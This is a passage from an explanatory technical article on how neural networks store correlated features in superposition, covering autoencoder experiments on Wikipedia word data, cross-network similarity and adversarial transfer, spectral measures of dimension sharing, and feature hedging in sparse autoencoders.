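These artificial sets are either perfectly correlated or perfectly exclusive. Prieto and colleagues instead used the correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a Wikipedia corpus, leaving out words such as "the" and "of", and recorded which of them appear in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each block becomes a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, one for each word. They used 1,621,198 blocks for training and 180,133 for validation. Unlike in a language model, the researchers know every feature in advance.

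They trained the same kind of tied-weight autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues, and a linear version without the ReLU. If wᵢ is the direction of word i and fᵢ is its value, the output for word i before the ReLU is

|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ,

where the sum runs over all other words and bᵢ is the bias. The first term is the signal, the contribution of the word itself. The second is interference. When features are sparse and independent, the interference is unrelated to fᵢ. The network then needs directions of length close to 1, so that the signal is strong enough, and a negative bias to cut off the noise.

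Interference between correlated features can contribute to the correct output. Suppose five words always occur together and the layer has one dimension for them. The layer gives all five the same vector, with squared length 0.2. When the words are on, the output for each is 0.2 from itself plus 0.2 from each of the other four, which adds up to 1. Interference supplies four fifths of that total. When the words are off, the output is 0, so the layer gets both cases right without a threshold.

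The general condition is that the rank of the features' covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, is at most the width d. After the bias accounts for each feature's average, a linear autoencoder then reconstructs every feature exactly. The interference on feature i equals (1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ, which is the part missing from the signal. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Real text satisfies the condition only approximately, because some variation lies outside the d strongest directions. That variation can still push inactive words above zero, so a ReLU with a negative bias remains useful.

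### Why weight decay favors sharing

Weight decay also favors the low-rank solution. It penalizes the sum of squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions when the weights are tied. A network that filters interference needs a length of about 1 for every feature it represents, so its total is about m, the number of features. The best low-rank solution has a total of exactly d, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the filtering network and 1,000 for the low-rank solution.

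The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since a filtering network can drop rare features and so use fewer weights. If it kept 4,000 words, it would still need four times as many weights as the low-rank solution.

To see which solution training finds, Prieto and colleagues made artificial data for twelve features arranged in a circle. Each sample has a random position on the circle, and features near that position are more likely to be on, so neighbors are correlated and features half a circle apart rarely occur together. The linear autoencoder learned the strongest principal components at every width, and the ReLU autoencoder did the same at widths below six. From six to ten dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder instead arranged the features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs, and a ReLU can separate two features that seldom occur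 together, as with the exclusive pairs above. At twelve dimensions, each feature had its own dimension. Prieto and colleagues also tried data laid out on a figure of eight and on a sphere. The two autoencoders again learned the same solution at widths of two and three, and different solutions at larger widths.

### What width does to clusters

On the Wikipedia data, a network with 200 dimensions placed related words near one another, in clusters such as verbs, proper names and sports. At 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but weight decay restored them. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, in the same order as in the correlations between the words. A separately trained linear decoder recovered an average of 98% of the variance in each month's feature (R² = 0.98).

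"Christmas" lies near the winter months on that circle, so "December" raises its output. A text that names all twelve months barely raises it, because the contributions from opposite sides of the circle cancel. This cancellation prevents a false positive, whereas in the triangle of the first section it erased three features that were all on.

As the network got wider, the months moved toward right angles, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern. This fits the order Elhage and colleagues found, even though one study reports correlated features at right angles and the other reports them bunched together. Correlated features get separate directions when there is room and share directions when there isn't, and frequent features get room first. Clusters in a trained network are therefore a sign of too little room at least as much as of correlation.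 Longer text blocks also increased the sharing, because they activate more words and can be described with fewer principal components.

Prieto and colleagues then counted how many words the 800-dimensional network could recover, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, fewer than the layer had dimensions. Another 4,073 words reached the threshold only with the ReLU. The remaining 5,405 words, more than half of the vocabulary, presumably reached it with neither. The layer therefore held more features than it had dimensions, but mainly by using the ReLU to filter interference.

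### Words that depend on their context

A network can rely heavily on correlations between features to recover a word. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames each have an R² above 0.5 on the validation texts, but the network recovers almost nothing when the input is one of these words alone. In 81% of the validation texts that contain "Beatles", the output for the word was closer to the correct value than when the word appeared alone. "Christmas" is frequent enough to have a longer direction, but alone it still gives an output of only 0.2, where the correct value is 1. The output for the weather abbreviation "mbar" was more accurate in context than alone in every validation text that contained it.

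The network reconstructs unusual combinations of features less accurately. A negative bias keeps it from outputting "Christmas" for every text about December, but also lowers the output for "Christmas" in a text about something else. This barely raises the average reconstruction error, because such texts are rare. Under a guarantee that covers every admissible input, each of them would count as a failure.

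A word's membership in a meaningful cluster is also weak evidence that the network stores that word. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, the science words fell into subgroups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology, although the network could recover many of them only partially. The directions that related words share place a word near the others in its group but don't distinguish it from them.

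Prieto and colleagues found the same kinds of patterns in a second text collection and in a small transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far, though that task still consists of recovering words. They note that all their autoencoders have tied weights and that they have no complete theory of when networks use sharing rather than filtering.

### The same arrangement in different networks

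If correlations shape the feature directions, networks that start from different random weights should end up more alike when the data are correlated. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026) with a classification task. Each class is a feature with its own inputs, which carry evidence for it. The network compresses all the inputs through a narrow linear layer, then has to name the class with the most evidence.

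They used three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs are independent. In the second, classes come in pairs whose inputs switch on together. In the third, the classes lie on a circle and neighbors tend to be active at the same time, which they call global correlation. For each kind, they trained ten networks and listed the cosine similarity of every pair of class directions in each network. The score is the correlation between two networks' lists, averaged over all 45 pairs of networks. Identical arrangements score 1, even if one is a rotated copy of the other.

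| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Global |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 classes in 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes in 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes in 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Paired classes ended up at right angles, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, but the pairing did not constrain the rest of the arrangement. This also explains the drop in the middle column, since the pairing fixes three of the 15 angles with six classes but only 45 of 4,005 with 90. Global correlation constrains all the classes at once, so the arrangement hardly varies between networks.

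Stevinson and colleagues studied adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. Attacks designed for one network worked on another 5% of the time with independent data, 33% with paired data and 98% with globally correlated data. Overlaps between feature directions determine which small changes succeed, so networks with the same overlaps are vulnerable to the same attacks.

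The classes in an image classifier are mutually exclusive features, because every training picture has exactly one label. Stevinson and colleagues forced image networks to pass ten classes through two dimensions. A ResNet-50, a standard image network, still classified 94.5% of pictures correctly, compared with 97.2% when it had ten dimensions. This works because the network only has to find the class with the largest read. If ten unit vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, the read is 1 for the correct class and 0.81 for its nearest rivals. A vision transformer, another type of image network, classified only 59% correctly with two dimensions and 89% with ten. The gap between the two networks shows that ten exclusive classes fit in two dimensions only if the earlier layers separate the pictures cleanly.

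Vision transformers trained from different starting points arranged the ten classes in similar orders, with "cat" close to "dog". The labels can't explain this order, because no two of them ever occur together. Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how often the network confuses two classes. When they started from a network already trained on millions of other images, accuracy was close to 100%, the classes were about equally spaced, and their order varied at random.

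### Measuring how features share dimensions

Comparing directions two at a time can miss the structure of a whole layer. Elhage and colleagues assigned each feature a fraction of a dimension, |wᵢ|⁴ divided by the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1, each member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and each corner of a triangle scores 2/3. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this measure. In its example, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a third axis. The five fractions add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

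The total cannot exceed the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when it reaches this limit, each feature lies in a single eigenspace of the matrix WWᵀ. An eigenspace is a set of directions that the matrix stretches by the same factor, which is 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the opposite pair. Different eigenspaces are at right angles, so features in different ones don't interfere, and the features within an eigenspace spread evenly over it. Relabeling the features doesn't change WWᵀ, so one can find the groups without knowing which features belong together.

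In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features each, Ivanov and colleagues found totals close to the limit, falling slightly short when features were very sparse. Those runs used independent features, so they don't show the effect of correlation. The proof depends only on the weights, so it also applies to the low-rank solution of Prieto and colleagues. In that solution, each feature's fraction is its squared length, and the fractions add up to exactly d, so the layer is at the limit. But WWᵀ stretches every direction by the same factor, 1, so all 10,000 words fall into a single group and the method can't separate the months from the Beatles.

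A layer can also reach the limit without its features being readable. The five words that shared one dimension have a fraction of 1/5 each, which adds up to one dimension whether or not they always occur together. The layer recovers all five if they do, but only roughly their total if they don't.

Ivanov and colleagues distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. In incidental interference, features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" may share dimensions because they almost never occur together. In structural interference, features such as the days of the week may share a plane because their order matters. It may not be possible to tell from the weights alone which reason applies, since exclusive pairs in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues formed the same opposite pairs as heads and tails.

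### Feature hedging

Everything above relies on knowing the features in advance. In a language model, researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, and correlation distorts the estimate. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe what happens when the autoencoder has fewer latents than the model has features. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent on two features whose directions were at right angles, so that one feature had to go unrepresented:

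- When the features were independent, the latent learned the first one cleanly.
- When the second could be on only together with the first, the latent mixed in some of the second, with about a quarter of the weight of the first.
- When the two were positively correlated without a strict rule, the same mixing occurred, unless the penalty on active latents was high.
- When they were negatively correlated, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second, and a higher penalty didn't help.

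This happens because the autoencoder minimizes squared error. Suppose the first feature is on alone in 30% of inputs, both are on in 10%, and the second is never on alone. A latent that points exactly along the first feature misses the second whenever it is on, for an average error of 0.1. Tilting the latent by about 17° toward the second feature adds a small error on the 30% but greatly reduces the error on the 10%, so the average falls to 0.07. The network of Elhage and colleagues merged correlated partners for the same reason. Here, though, the merging happens in the autoencoder used to study the model, and the model itself may keep the two features fully apart.

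Hedging is worse in narrower autoencoders, unlike feature absorption, which is worse in wider ones. To measure hedging, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and checked how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions. If the old latents had contained no components of other features, the new latents would have had nothing to remove from them. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much stronger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even the widest, with 65,536, showed some. The researchers also tested a small Llama model to check the Gemma results.

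In one case, a newly added latent fired on style sheets in web page code. The old latent that changed most had been tracking "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link to style sheets. That latent had apparently also represented part of the style sheet feature.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption, but their inner groups of latents are in effect very narrow autoencoders, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the inner groups in the training loss so that absorption and hedging partly cancel. When each group had three quarters the weight of the next larger one, the autoencoder outperformed both standard and Matryoshka autoencoders on several benchmarks. They don't expect any single setting to cancel both distortions for all features.

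Hedging makes it much harder to tell how models arrange correlated features. It tilts the latents of positively correlated features toward each other and those of negatively correlated features apart, and a model short of space would produce the same pattern. Finding related latents close together is therefore poor evidence that the model placed the features close together. Experiments on known features, such as the Wikipedia experiments, avoid this problem.

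### Storing is easier than computing

Except for the classifiers, all the networks in these experiments reproduce their input. They are therefore evidence about storage, and their savings may not carry over to a layer that computes.

If the covariance matrix has exactly rank d, every on/off pattern lies in a flat d-dimensional slice of the space of feature values. Some d of the features then determine all the others, so at most 2ᵈ patterns can occur, which is the number that d unconstrained features produce with one neuron each. The 10,000 words would be weighted sums of 1,000 of them, plus constants. Constructive interference of this kind lets a layer represent more features without storing more information, and a later layer needs no neurons to compute the additional features.

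Real text departs from the low-rank case, and an AND often has to detect those departures. For example, a text may mention both Christmas and July. If the network outputs 0.2 for "Christmas", because nothing else in the text suggests the season, and 1 for "July", the sum is 1.2. The usual AND threshold of 1.5 would miss the combination. A threshold of 1.1 would catch it but would leave almost no margin over a text about July alone.

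Correlated features that share directions also take more width to tell apart. Suppose "Christmas" and "December" have unit directions with an overlap of c. A probe at right angles to "December" keeps only √(1 − c²) of the signal for "Christmas", while the random interference stays the same size, so restoring the original margin takes 1/(1 − c²) times the width. That is a third more dimensions for an overlap of 0.5 and more than five times as many for an overlap of 0.9. If the features are fully merged, no width is enough, because the AND, the OR and the two features themselves are indistinguishable.

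A network trained on a task that needs those distinctions would presumably use capacity to represent them, but none of these experiments trained a layer to compute ANDs of correlated features. The layers in earlier sections that learned ANDs or ReLUs were trained on randomly chosen active sets.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment with uncorrelated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to say in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another, for the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. The learned vectors nevertheless formed a map of the United States, and a linear probe predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when only the directions in the vector space that encoded the coordinates were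 kept, and to 22% when only those directions were removed.

In each of the two input slots, the 1,000 cities are mutually exclusive, and the network represented each city mostly by two numbers, because subtracting coordinates gives the answer. Prieto and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that adds whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. That network arranged the numbers on circles. In both cases the arrangement follows from what the network has to compute, and knowing which inputs occur together would not have been enough to predict it.
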